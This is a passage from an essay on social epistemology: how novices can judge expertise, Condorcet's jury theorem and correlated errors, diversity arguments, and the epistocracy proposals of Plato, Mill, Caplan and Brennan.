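Levy replies that even garages provide less of this evidence than they seem to, because a repair that works may still have been unnecessary. A driver who wants to know whether her mechanic replaces brake pads too readily would have to compare him with other mechanics whose customers drive as she does. In public disputes, the experts may not agree on what happened. Economists and epidemiologists disagreed about whether COVID-19 lockdowns did more harm than good, which depends partly on how many people die when an economy slows. One study linked the 2008 recession to at least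 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another linked it to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries. But there is also evidence that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. Nobody can check the accuracy of a forecast of such deaths until that conflict is resolved.

Levy adds that where track records are easy to read, people have already used them to settle the dispute. This explains well why famous controversies are so hard for novices to judge, but it is less convincing about new choices. A family that has just moved to a town has not yet used the local surgeons' records, and those records may be enough for them to choose a surgeon.

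Luck can also mislead people who have complete and accurate records. If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one of them will get all ten right, and that person is the one the public will hear about. Huang's *Track Records* uses a computer simulation to study what happens when a community trusts those of its members who succeed early. Simulated scientists tried to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, each scientist tossed the coin once and could see how well the others had predicted the tosses so far. The scientists differed in how well they reasoned from the tosses and in how much weight they gave the opinions of those with the best records.

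Listening to the best performers made the group less accurate on average than if its members had all worked alone. It also weakened the link between scientists' standing in the group and the accuracy of their beliefs. In the first few rounds, some scientists did well by luck, and the rest moved towards their opinions. After that, everyone's predictions were so similar that their records no longer distinguished good scientists from bad ones. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited 50 rounds before listening to anyone.

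The simulated scientists also influenced one another, so the result does not apply directly to a patient who compares surgeons without influencing them. It does apply if she relies on the surgeons' reputation among their colleagues. A reputation is better evidence if the colleagues formed their opinions after seeing many results. If a whole profession has followed one early success, its agreement may be little better as evidence than that success alone.

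### The criteria applied to climate change

Anderson wants to show that people with a high school education and access to the web can use such signs together. She says a layperson should ask whether those who make a claim have expertise, are honest and answer to other researchers, and whether the trustworthy ones agree. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, misleading statistics and false accounts of what opponents say. Researchers fail to answer to others if they refuse to share data without good reason, go to the press before making their case to experts, or repeat claims that others have refuted. She advises laypeople to accept a consensus despite a handful of dissenters, and to suspend judgement if there is no consensus yet.

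She tests this on whether human activity is warming the climate, using only what a simple web search turned up in about 2010, mostly Wikipedia and the pages it linked to. One survey of the scientific literature found that 75% of papers accepted human-caused warming, explicitly or by implication, 25% took no position, and none rejected it. In a survey of climatologists who actively published on climate change, 97% agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. A third study found similar support among researchers with at least 20 publications on climate. The unconvinced minority had published about half as much as the others.

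Opponents could point to a petition with 31,072 signatures. The signers included 3,697 who claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences, and about 1,400 who claimed a doctorate in a subject related to climate. *Scientific American* randomly sampled 30 of the signers who claimed such doctorates and found one active researcher. If the sample was typical, a few dozen active climate researchers supported the petition.

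Anderson also compares how the two sides dealt with mistakes. In 1998 a team published a reconstruction of past temperatures that showed a steep recent rise, and critics attacked it in 2003. The National Academy of Sciences investigated and found errors, but confirmed the substance of the result. One of the original researchers published corrected work based on better data, and other scientists found the same unusual warming using different methods. Some opponents ignored all this and went on alleging fraud in the 1998 paper. A reader can follow these events without understanding the statistics, and the use of different methods is some evidence that the later teams did not copy the first.

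Although the signs pointed clearly to the right answer and anybody could find them, many Americans did not accept it. In a 2010 Gallup poll, 48% thought claims about the seriousness of global warming were exaggerated, up from 30% in 2006. Anderson blames misleading media, the tendency of people with different politics to live apart, and the influence of people's values on whom they regard as an expert. She reports an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people photographs of supposed authors with strong academic credentials, along with statements about climate risk. When the author warned of a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, but only 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the author said the risk was low, the figures were 51% and 86%.

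Both groups saw the same credentials and gave them more weight when they liked the conclusion. This is sometimes reasonable, because someone with good reason to think the risk is high should trust an expert who denies it a little less. But people who rely on indirect signs because they cannot judge the question have no such reason, and their values do not give them one.

Levy draws a different lesson from disputes like this one. He thinks both sides already use the signs, and that people use them to extend trust they already have. People who trust the national academies and the mainstream press learn from them who the experts are, while people who trust other institutions learn to trust different experts. Levy compares a novice who tries to settle the matter independently to a scientist who judges someone else's field, and he thinks the novice is at least as unreliable. Anderson's demonstration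 is open to this objection because it relies on Wikipedia to report the surveys correctly, so it would not have helped a reader who believed that Wikipedia's editors were part of the deception.

But Levy's conclusion seems too strong. People seldom distrust everything, and some of what they trust is common ground. A sceptic about climate science may accept that a petition's signers should be climate researchers, and may be surprised by how few of the signers are. He may also trust weather forecasts and satellite navigation because he has seen them work. Levy is most convincing about people who distrust every source that could report the signs to them. Anderson's half-hour of searching could still help people who are undecided or have never looked.

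### Signs that impostors know about

An impostor who learns which signs people look for will try to acquire them. If 90% of experts and 10% of impostors have some sign, seeing it multiplies the odds that a person is an expert by nine. If impostors then copy it until 80% of them have it, seeing it multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. Its absence also becomes weaker evidence, dividing the odds by two instead of nine.

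A sign therefore keeps its value only if it is much harder for an impostor to get than for an expert. Impostors can easily adopt a confident manner, agree to debate, win prizes from friendly institutes and collect long lists of signatures. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that a witness's demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is money to be made from it, as in the courts. A real doctorate takes years to earn, so it still excludes most people who know nothing, but it doesn't protect against an expert who goes rogue afterwards.

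Evidence about an expert's interests is reliable only if somebody enforces disclosure, because a sponsor can otherwise route money through a neutral-sounding foundation. A statement that damages the speaker's own interests is better evidence, but only if the damage is serious, because a clever advocate will admit a small fault to win trust for a large claim. Agreement among experts is easy to fake when the public sees only the number of names, but it is hard to fake when the experts are rivals who used different methods, because an impostor would have to recruit many competent people and keep them all quiet.

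A track record is the indirect sign that is hardest to fake. A charlatan who knows that people will check his eclipse predictions still has to get them right, so he must learn astronomy or copy from someone who has. He can cheat if he chooses his own questions, words his answers vaguely or deletes his failures, so someone else has to set the questions and keep the answers. Where failures are rare or come late, as in dam inspection and perhaps AI auditing, there may be no useful track record.

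Most of these safeguards are beyond an individual novice, who cannot force a company to disclose its funding or make a forecaster keep his old predictions online. Levy would rather improve the signs than teach people to read them. He compares the situation to the growth of large markets, where buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller and came to depend partly on trade associations and government rules. He wants similar arrangements to make real experts more visible than charlatans, but he admits that whoever runs them will be tempted to abuse the power.

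## The view that many noisy judgements add up to a good one

Novices who are bad at recognising expertise may still help to choose an expert if thousands of them choose together and their mistakes differ. Aristotle gives an early version of this idea in the *Politics*, shortly before his remarks about users who judge houses and rudders. In the translation at Classical Wisdom, he says that many ordinary people may together be better than the few good ones, just as a shared feast is better than a dinner that one person pays for. He adds that the many judge music and poetry better than one man does, because each understands some part and together they understand the whole.

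Aristotle doubts that this is true of every crowd, since the same argument would then apply to animals. He would let ordinary citizens elect officials, but he thinks it dangerous to let them hold the great offices. He also says the many are useful when they combine with better citizens, just as impure food mixed with pure food can be more wholesome than a little pure food alone. Hatzistavrou (2021), in *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many*, points out that this comparison conflicts with the one to a feast, because it implies that the many need the better citizens.

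Hatzistavrou thinks the crowd in the feast passage resembles the citizen-soldiers who rule in the constitution Aristotle calls a polity. All of them are accomplished in military matters, and the "few best" are only the most accomplished among them. The many understand politics less well than the best, but they have more experience between them, and they combine it by adding up separate judgements instead of debating until they agree on reasons. If this reading is right, Aristotle never claimed that a crowd of ignorant people could outdo the wise.

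Adding up partial judgements can work. Suppose a town is choosing between two candidates to run its hospital. Five qualities matter equally, and the first candidate is better in three of them. Each voter knows about only one quality, chosen at random, and votes accordingly. The better candidate then gets about 60% of the votes, although no voter could have compared the two as a whole. The method fails when one quality outweighs the rest. Suppose four voters are choosing between two surgeons, and each knows about a different quality. If one surgeon is more punctual, friendlier and cheaper, but the other's patients are more likely to survive, the first surgeon wins by three votes to one.

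### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 Condorcet described another way in which a crowd can do well. Every voter judges the whole question, and their mistakes cancel out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, his theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct, and it makes two assumptions about the voters:

1. Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is greater than one half.
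2. Whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are.

The majority is then more likely to be right the more voters there are, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as their number grows. (The number has to be odd, to avoid ties.) For *n* voters, this probability is the sum, over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of

C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right.

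| Voters | Majority right if each is right 49% of the time | 51% of the time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 51% | 60% |
| 11 | 47% | 53% | 75% |
| 101 | 42% | 58% | 98% |
| 1,001 | 26% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 10,001 | 2% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A larger group of voters is more likely to be right because chance variation grows more slowly than the voters' small advantage. Among 1,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, about 511 will be right on average, which is 10 more than a majority needs. But that number typically varies by about 16 from one vote to the next, so the majority is often wrong. With 10,001 voters, the average surplus is 100 and the typical variation is only 50.

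By the same arithmetic, if each member of a crowd is right slightly less than half the time, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the crowd grows. Doing worse than chance takes false beliefs, not just ignorance, as with the beginner who picks the worse adviser. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters have such beliefs about economic policy.

Condorcet's first assumption also requires everyone to be equally accurate, and larger groups can do worse if newcomers know less than the people already there. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time decides by majority vote with two laypeople who are each right 60% of the time. The three will be right only 79% of the time. About 40 such laypeople voting without her would match the expert's accuracy.

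Someone who knew each voter's accuracy, *p*, could do better by weighting each vote by the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The expert's vote would then count for a little more than five lay votes. But whoever sets the weights must already know who the expert is, so they must have solved the recognition problem before the vote.

When votes count equally, some people would help most by abstaining, even if they are slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The economist McMurray explains that, for any spread of expertise, people above a certain threshold of accuracy should keep voting however large the electorate becomes. For instance, if accuracy is spread evenly between 50% and 60%, the threshold is about 53%, so roughly the least accurate third should abstain. McMurray finds that in simple examples like this, a sizeable majority should still vote. He admits that the formula has limited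 practical use, because nobody can readily measure voters' accuracy.

The theorem also requires that the voters are answering the same question and that the question has a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a presidential election, where it may be unclear whether voters are supposed to pick the candidate who would best promote the public good or the one who would best satisfy their preferences. If half do one and half do the other, a majority for one candidate is hard to interpret as evidence of anything.

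### Errors that voters share

A secret ballot stops one person's vote from influencing another's, but it doesn't make their mistakes independent. Voters read the same newspapers and watch the same debates, and jurors listen to the same witnesses. A witness who lies convincingly can mislead several jurors at once.

Suppose the public evidence about the candidates is sound in 80% of elections and misleading in 20%. Each voter has a 65% chance of being right when the evidence is sound and a 35% chance when it is misleading, which comes to 59% overall. If voters' errors were independent, the majority of 1,001 voters would almost always be right. But because they share the same evidence, the majority is almost always right when it is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading. The majority is therefore right in only about 80% of elections, and would do no better with a hundred million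 voters.

Considering the two kinds of election separately does not save Condorcet's result. Once the shared evidence is held fixed, the voters' remaining mistakes may well be independent, but in the elections with misleading evidence the voters are no longer better than a coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. Each assumption is plausible under some descriptions of the situation, but hardly any description makes both plausible together. The entry favours a version of the theorem that assumes only that voters are more often in easy situations than in equally difficult ones. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off below certainty, at 80% in the example.

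A popular commentator can have the same effect as misleading evidence. Suppose each voter in a very large electorate would be right 55% of the time judging alone, and a commentator is right 70% of the time. If 5% of the voters copy him, the majority is still right when he is wrong, since 55% of the remaining 95% is about 52% of the electorate. If 10% copy him, only 49.5% of the electorate votes correctly when he is wrong. The majority is then right only when he is, so its chance of being right falls from nearly 100% to 70%.

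Each copier acted sensibly, because copying raised her own accuracy from 55% to 70%. *Are good leaders truly good*, a study of such opinion leaders, notes that voters who know how good a leader is should consider this when deciding how far to trust him. That is good advice for a person who has to choose alone, such as a patient, but in this electorate it would encourage more people to copy and make the group less accurate. Huang's simulated scientists similarly became less accurate when they listened early to the best performers.

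*When Networks Mislead* (2025) simulated elections in which partisans learned about two candidates through networks that distorted information in favour of their own side, while independents relied on noisier information of their own. When the candidates were nearly equal, partisans did better than independents because their networks gave them more information and the bias helped to break ties. When one candidate was overwhelmingly better, all groups converged on the right choice. The electorate was most vulnerable when the difference was large enough to matter but small enough for partisan bias to hide it. The width of this range depends on the assumed strength of the bias, but many real elections plausibly fall inside it.

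Discussion makes the members of a group better informed, but it also makes them more likely to share the same mistake. Before a jury deliberates, one juror may have noticed a hole in the alibi while another has thought hard about the fingerprints. Afterwards all twelve have considered both, but if the police planted the fingerprints, all twelve are more likely to go wrong together. Juries gain the most from discussion when their members start out with different information, because they have more to tell one another.

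To get closer to Condorcet's result, a group needs more separate pieces of evidence, such as several tests on a patient instead of several readings of one test. Even separate tests can share a fault, for instance if they all come from the same bad batch.

### Choosing a person from many ratings

Condorcet's theorem is about choosing between two options, but people looking for an expert often have more than two candidates. Suppose ten candidates apply for a job, and their skill follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A rater gives each candidate a score equal to their true skill plus an error, and the scores correlate 0.3 with skill.

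The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean score. Only part of that lead is due to skill, because the top-rated candidate has usually been lucky with the rater too. If ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with skill, the top-rated candidate's skill is on average 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46 standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than that of about two-thirds of all candidates. A perfect rater would always pick the most skilled of the ten, whose skill is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

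Now let *n* people rate every candidate, and average their scores. Call the correlation of a single rater's scores with skill *r*, and let *s* be the share of each rater's error variance that all the raters have in common. The average score then correlates with skill by

*R* = 1 / √(1 + *v*(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)), where *v* = 1/*r*² − 1.

Here *v* is the variance of a single rater's error, on a scale where skill has a variance of 1. When *r* is 0.3, *v* is about 10.1. Averaging divides the independent part of the error by *n* and leaves the shared part unchanged. The top-rated of the ten candidates has an average skill of 1.54 × *R*.

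| Raters | All errors independent | One-tenth of error variance shared | Half of error variance shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.47 | 1.06 | 0.62 |
| Unlimited | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.63 |

Together, a hundred poor raters with independent errors do nearly as well as a perfect judge. But if they share half of their error variance, ten raters get most of the possible benefit, and adding a million more improves the choice by less than 0.03. In general, if raters share a fraction *s* of their error variance, an unlimited crowd does only as well as 1/*s* independent raters, which is two when half of the variance is shared and ten when a tenth is.

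Errors of this kind arise when a candidate's confident manner impresses everyone who meets him, and experiments on voters suggest that they do rely on some of the same misleading signs. One remedy is to show different raters different evidence. Suppose that half of a very large crowd sees only the interviews and the other half sees only the candidates' past work. If each group still shares half of its error variance, but the two groups' errors are unrelated, the top-rated candidate's average skill rises from 0.63 to 0.82, although no individual rater has improved.

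### An election model that predicts mediocre winners

In the examples so far, voters judge all candidates equally well. But if Kruger and Dunning are right that people who lack a skill are also bad at judging it, excellent candidates will be harder to recognise than ordinary ones. In 2012 Live Science's *People Aren't Smart Enough for Democracy to Flourish, Scientists Say* described a computer model by Mato Nagel, a sociologist in Germany, that applied this idea to elections. Nagel assumed that leadership skill follows a bell curve among voters and that no voter can recognise a candidate as more skilled than the voter is. In his simulations, candidates only slightly better than average always won. He concluded that democracies rarely or never elect the best leaders, and that their advantage over other systems is that they keep out below-average ones.

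The two assumptions in the Live Science report are not enough by themselves to produce this result. In the simplest model that uses them, each voter judges candidates' skill correctly up to her own level, and all candidates above that level look the same to her. If two candidates look equally good, she tosses a coin.

Let *a* be the skill of the worse of two candidates, and F(*a*) the fraction of voters who are no more skilled than he is. These voters can't tell him from his rival, so they split evenly. Everyone else can see that the rival is better and votes for her. She therefore expects a share of

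(1 − F(*a*)) + F(*a*)/2 = 1 − F(*a*)/2.

The better candidate's expected share of the vote is more than half unless every voter is less skilled than the worse candidate. If he is at the median, so that half of the voters are no more skilled than he is, she can expect 75% of the vote. If he is at the 99th percentile, she can expect 50.5%, because only one voter in a hundred can see the difference.

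With a lead that small, she would win only about 62% of the time in an electorate of 1,001. But with a million voters, about 10,000 can tell the candidates apart, and the random votes of the other 990,000 so nearly cancel out that she is almost certain to win. The same holds with more candidates, because the most skilled one gets at least an equal share of the votes of people who cannot see that she is the best, and all the votes of those who can. So voters who cannot recognise excellence would still elect the best candidate on offer, as long as they choose at random when they see no difference.

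Explaining why mediocre candidates win therefore takes a further assumption, and a small change to the tie-breaking rule is enough. Suppose that voters who see no difference choose the candidate closer to their own level, perhaps because he talks more like them. The worse candidate then gets F(*a*) of the vote and wins whenever he is above the median. A candidate just above the median beats everyone. The voters below him, who are a majority, prefer him to anybody better, and more than half of all voters can see that he is better than any candidate below the median. This matches the result that Live Science reports, although Nagel may have reached it another way.

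A weaker bias can also defeat the best candidate. If voters who see no difference between the candidates choose the worse one with probability *q*, the worse candidate wins a large election when *q* is greater than 1/(2F(*a*)).

| Worse candidate's skill, as a percentile of voters | Share of undiscerning voters he needs |
|---|---|
| 99th | more than 50.5% |
| 75th | more than 67% |
| 60th | more than 83% |
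| 50th | he can at best tie |

A slight difference in appearance could decide an election between two outstanding candidates. But a candidate below the median can't beat a better one, even with the support of every voter who can't tell them apart. The model therefore gives stronger support to Nagel's claim that elections keep out bad leaders than to his claim that they keep out excellent ones. It does so only because it assumes that voters never misjudge anyone less skilled than themselves, and a charming but incompetent candidate may well fool more capable people.

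Voters might also end up with mediocre leaders for reasons unrelated to how well they judge candidates. Rice Business' *Picking the right political candidate in the selection and election process* describes a theory in which the parties are responsible. Under this theory, parties have less reason to nominate their best people when elections are less competitive, which it predicts will be the case under proportional systems. Voters who could recognise an excellent candidate would then seldom have the chance to vote for one.

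### The argument from diversity

In *Democratic Reason*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore gives a reason to expect that the people in a crowd will not all make the same mistake. She argues that including more people in a decision tends to bring in more cognitive diversity, meaning different ways of seeing and solving a problem, so the many should be smarter than the few, other things being equal. She relies on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability".

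The theorem is about people who search for the best answer to a problem, each starting where the last one got stuck. It assumes that nobody replaces an answer with a worse one and that nobody can always find the best answer alone. It also assumes that one method is better on average than all the others, and that for every answer short of the best, somebody in the population can improve on it. Hong and Page concluded that a large enough group picked at random from a large pool will then do better than an equally large group of the pool's best individuals.

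A small example shows why. Suppose a problem has four answers, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Ann always gets from 1 or 2 to 3, but she can't improve on 3. Ben can get from 3 to 4, but he is stuck if he starts at 1 or 2. If all four starting points are equally likely, Ann averages 3.25 points and Ben averages 2.75.

In a large population where half the people think like Ann and half like Ben, the ten best individuals all think like Ann. They still average 3.25 points because they all get stuck in the same place. All but about one in 500 randomly drawn groups of ten include both kinds of people, and a group with both kinds always reaches 4 points.

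In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that Hong and Page's theorem was false as stated. They had overlooked problems in which several answers are equally good, so that a group can move from one answer to another without making progress. This is easy to fix by assuming that no two answers have the same value. Her more serious objection was that the repaired theorem proves very little. Its assumptions guarantee that, for every imperfect answer, a big enough random group will contain somebody who can improve it, while the "best individuals" are all copies of one person who sometimes gets stuck.

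The example supports her point. An employer who wanted a strong team, and noticed that ten Anns all got stuck at the same answer, would hire Ann and Ben instead. The theorem gives good reason not to choose a committee purely by individual test scores, but little reason to reject a committee of experts who differ from one another, as real experts often do.

Hong and Page also ran simulations in which problem solvers looked for the highest number on a ring of random numbers, each using its own rule for how far ahead to look. Randomly chosen teams did better than teams of the top performers, whose rules were too similar. Thompson attributed this to randomness rather than diversity, and the philosopher Daniel Singer later defended diversity as the explanation. Patrick Grim and colleagues found in 2019 that the result depended on how random the numbers were. That matters for politics because a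 ring of purely random numbers has no patterns for an expert to learn, while the problems a finance minister faces are presumably more orderly.

For choosing experts, the theorem has a more basic limitation, which is that it assumes the group recognises a better answer as soon as somebody proposes it. Diversity makes it more likely that somebody in the group has the right answer, but the others still have to recognise it. When Ben suggests the fourth answer, Ann can see that it is worth more than hers, because both of them can read the score. Citizens who hear a new proposal from an economist have no such score, and Plato and his critics disagree about whether those citizens can tell a better proposal from a worse one.

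Landemore also has to show that the case for diverse groups supports giving everyone a vote. A writer on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016) objects that the theorem does not favour including every citizen, since an electorate of 200 million can do much worse than one of 5 million. The writer also thinks most citizens know too little about politics to have anything Landemore would count as a model of it. Ancell (2016), in *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)*, goes further, arguing that Hong and Page's results suggest at least some non-democratic systems would probably make better decisions than democracy. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends the mathematical criticism to Landemore's own argument.

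Brennan says that citizens lack diversity because they share the same wrong model of the world, a criticism the economist Arnold Kling considers his most devastating. If Brennan is right, adding more citizens repeats the error instead of correcting it. Gunn (2014) similarly complains in *Democracy and Epistocracy* that Landemore pays too little attention to where citizens get their beliefs.

But Landemore's basic idea does not depend on the theorem. In the example of the ten job candidates, reducing the shared part of the raters' error variance from a half to a tenth raises the best an unlimited crowd can do from 0.63 to 1.08, even if each rater is as poor a judge as before. Including more people helps in this way if they bring information that the others lack. Ten nurses who have worked under a candidate for hospital director would probably improve the town's choice more than ten thousand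 additional voters who saw the same television interview.

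## The argument that those who know should rule

If ten nurses can judge a hospital director better than ten thousand television viewers can, the town could give the nurses more votes, or let them decide alone. Plato, Mill and Brennan all defend some version of this idea for whole countries. They have to show that most citizens know little. Because people who know little can delegate, they also have to show that citizens choose their delegates badly and that somebody else would choose better.

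### Plato's ship, doctor and assembly

In Plato's *Republic* (1930 translation), Socrates compares a democratic city to a ship. The shipmaster, who stands for the people, is bigger and stronger than anyone else on board, but he is slightly deaf, sees poorly and knows little about navigation. The sailors quarrel over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer and they insist nobody can teach it. They drug the master or get him drunk, take command and feast on the stores. They praise as a great navigator whoever is best at persuading or forcing the master to let them rule. They call the true pilot a useless star-gazer because he has to study the seasons, the winds and the stars.

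The story is meant to show that the public lacks knowledge and cannot recognise who has it. Lack of knowledge alone need not sink the ship, because an owner who cannot navigate can hire a pilot. The crew is in danger because it mistakes taking the helm for knowing how to steer. Watching the pilot at work would not help the sailors recognise his skill, because they count his interest in the stars against him.

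Plato's *Gorgias* (1925 translation) returns to the doctor and the pastry cook, and this time the cook prosecutes the doctor before a jury of children. The cook tells them that the doctor cuts, burns and starves them and makes them swallow bitter drinks, whereas the cook gave them treats. If the doctor answered truthfully that he did it all for their health, the children would shout him down. The cook's charges are true, but the children would side with him because they don't understand how pain now leads to health later. A minister who raises taxes to prevent a debt crisis is in much the same position as the doctor. Voters differ somewhat from the children, though, because adults do agree to painful operations when they have seen other patients recover.

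Plato's *Protagoras* (1924 translation) gives an example of people who lack a skill but can recognise those who have it. Socrates observes that when the Athenian assembly discusses a building it sends for builders, and when it discusses ships it sends for shipwrights. If anyone else tries to advise, the citizens laugh and shout until he gives up, however handsome, rich or well-born he is. But when they discuss how to run the state, a smith, a shoemaker or a merchant may speak, and nobody objects that he never had a teacher.

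Socrates takes the assembly's behaviour as evidence that political skill cannot be taught, and adds that even Pericles failed to pass his skill on to his sons. Protagoras replies with a myth in which Zeus gives everyone a share of justice, because cities could not exist if only a few had it. If either of them is right, there is no small group of trained political experts to put in charge. The case for rule by the wise works only if politics has real experts, as navigation does, and the public does not recognise them the way it recognises expert shipbuilders.

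In the *Republic*, Plato says that people who need government should go to those who know how to govern, just as a sick man should go to the doctor's door. But they have to identify those people first, and Plato himself says that most of those who claim to be philosophers are impostors. According to the argument in the *Charmides*, only another philosopher could tell the real ones from the impostors. Established philosopher-rulers could choose their successors, but that doesn't explain how the first ones would be chosen.

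### Mill's extra votes

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill thought that a state could identify knowledgeable people well enough without assessing anyone individually. He wanted nearly every adult to have a vote, but he feared that manual labourers, who would be the majority, would vote with too little understanding and pass laws that favoured their own class. He therefore proposed giving some people two or more votes. He admitted that nobody can establish which of two individuals is wiser, but he thought one could compare large groups with reasonable accuracy.

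Wealth was the obvious way to form the groups, and Mill rejected it. The rich were better educated on average, but accident did much more than merit to make people rich, and nobody could be sure that learning more would raise their income. People would find a wealth test "supremely odious", and their hatred of it would discredit the whole idea of extra votes. (He would still have left existing property-based double votes in place until the country had a better test.)

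Mill wanted to measure education, but England had no national system of examinations, so he used occupation as a substitute. He reasoned that an employer works with his head more than a labourer does, a foreman is generally more intelligent than the men under him, and a banker has more complicated interests to manage than a shopkeeper. To qualify for extra votes, a person would have to do the job successfully for perhaps three years, so that nobody could take it in name only to get the votes. Graduates and members of the professions would qualify at once, and anyone else, however poor, could qualify by passing a voluntary examination.

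Under this plan, customers and employers decide who succeeds in business, universities and professional bodies decide who qualifies, and the state only counts the results. Like other indirect signs, these results may indicate some other skill. A banker's customers learn whether he is good at banking, which is some evidence of intelligence but not much evidence that he understands schools or war. He also has a personal interest in the banking laws.

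Mill guarded against this last danger by insisting that the people with extra votes must never outweigh everyone else. If they make up a fraction *e* of the electorate and have *k* votes each, *k* must be less than (1 − *e*)/*e*. When 10% of voters qualify, they can have up to eight votes each. When 40% qualify, a second vote each breaks the rule, because they would then have 80 votes to the others' 60. In a country with many graduates, Mill's plan would need a much narrower test than a degree.

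He thought people would not resent having fewer votes than others if they could understand the reasons. He argued that denying people any vote insults them, but that only a fool takes offence at hearing that someone else's opinion deserves more weight. He would have opposed equal voting even if it produced good laws, because citizens would learn from it that ignorant people are entitled to as much power as knowledgeable ones.

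### Caplan on errors that do not cancel

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), Caplan accepts that random mistakes would cancel out, even in an almost entirely ignorant electorate. But he argues that voters' mistakes about economics are mostly in the same direction. Voters underestimate the benefits of markets, of trade with foreigners and of saving labour, and they think the economy is doing worse than it is.

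Suppose two candidates compete over tariffs. Many voters who would like the results of free trade vote for protection by mistake, and few make the opposite mistake. To win, both candidates then have to offer more protection than most voters would want if they understood its effects. Electing cleverer politicians would not solve this, because they would have to promise the tariffs too.

Caplan's main evidence is the *Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy* (1996), which the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University ran together. Interviewers telephoned 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists and asked both groups many of the same questions. The economists were a random sample of American Economic Association members who had doctorates, worked full-time as economists and specialised in domestic policy (Caplan 2001, *What Makes People Think like Economists?*).

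| Opinion | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| High spending on foreign aid is a major reason the economy is not doing better | 66% | 1% |
| Trade agreements have cost the United States jobs | 54% | 5% |
| Oil companies' pursuit of profit, more than supply and demand, explains the recent rise in petrol prices | 73% | 8% |
| Inadequate education and job training is a major reason the economy is not doing better | 64% | 67% |

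The first three gaps are very large, but they do not show which side is wrong. Economists are richer than most people and have safer jobs, so they might confuse their own interests with the country's. To test this, Caplan estimated what an average citizen would believe with a doctorate in economics but the same income, job security, party and ideology. Economists' higher income and job security explained less than a fifth of the gap. Allowing for ideology made the gap slightly larger, because the economists leaned mildly to the left.

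Caplan also found that educated people tend to answer more like economists. He is making the kind of argument Goldman recommends to novices, because he checks the experts' interests and looks for agreement from others. The agreement may be less independent than it looks, because many educated people have taken economics courses. Caplan considers whether education is partly brainwashing, but thinks it more likely that educated people know more and think more clearly.

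Kiewiet and Mattozzi (2008), in *Voter rationality and democratic government*, object that Caplan compares voters with economists, when he should ask whether voters oppose harmful policies. They argue that the biases disappear by that standard, because voters support free trade in absolute terms. The 1996 survey partly supports their argument, since 55% of the public said that trade agreements were good for the economy and 28% said they were bad. Caplan replied that they rely too heavily on a single question, and that the public differs from economists much more than the American far left differs from the far right.

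Kiewiet and Mattozzi's comparison is probably better for deciding who should rule, because voters can like trade much less than economists do and still elect governments that sign trade agreements. But the survey is good evidence that most of the public had not adopted economists' view on several questions where economists largely agree. This does not show that experts should have more power, and Caplan himself mainly recommends leaving more decisions to markets.

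### Brennan's incompetent juries

Mill and Caplan argue that ignorant voters get bad results. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, argues that such voters also wrong the people they help to govern. He imagines three juries that find a defendant guilty. One paid no attention to the trial, another relied on wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third convicted the defendant for being a Muslim. Enforcing any of these verdicts would be unjust.

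Brennan explains this by what he calls the competence principle, under which it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, because of a decision by an incompetent or morally unreasonable group. The same is true if a competent group decides incompetently or unreasonably. A jury that decided its other cases well has still wronged the defendant whose case it ignored.

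A lucky result does not excuse a bad method. In another of Brennan's examples, a doctor asks a witchdoctor how to treat a patient with bronchitis. The witchdoctor throws alphabet soup into burning fat, and the letters happen to spell the name of a drug. The doctor acts wrongly by prescribing it, even if it is the right drug.

Elections also impose serious decisions on people who cannot opt out, including children, foreign residents and voters who paid attention and lost. Brennan concludes that universal suffrage is unjust as democracies practise it. He claims only that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling others. He does not claim that knowing more gives anyone a right to rule, the step that the philosopher David Estlund attacks.

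Brennan's examples avoid the recognition problem because the jurors admit how they reached their verdict or other strong evidence reveals it, whereas voters rarely admit to voting at random. Courts can question prospective jurors one at a time, but a country would need a quicker way to sort millions of people, and he suggests an examination.

Brennan accepts that any examination would misclassify some people, and compares it to the voting age, which excludes some seventeen-year-olds who would vote better than many adults. He considers this only a mild injustice, and they eventually get the vote. People who failed an examination could study and try again, and a three-year-old prodigy who passed could vote. The comparison is fair with respect to errors, but a government can change the examination questions and can't easily change people's birth dates. Brennan concedes that a ruling party might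 use the examination to disenfranchise its opponents, and that nobody knows whether the results would be better than democracy's. He would try it first in one fairly uncorrupt American state, such as New Hampshire.

### Examinations and vetoes

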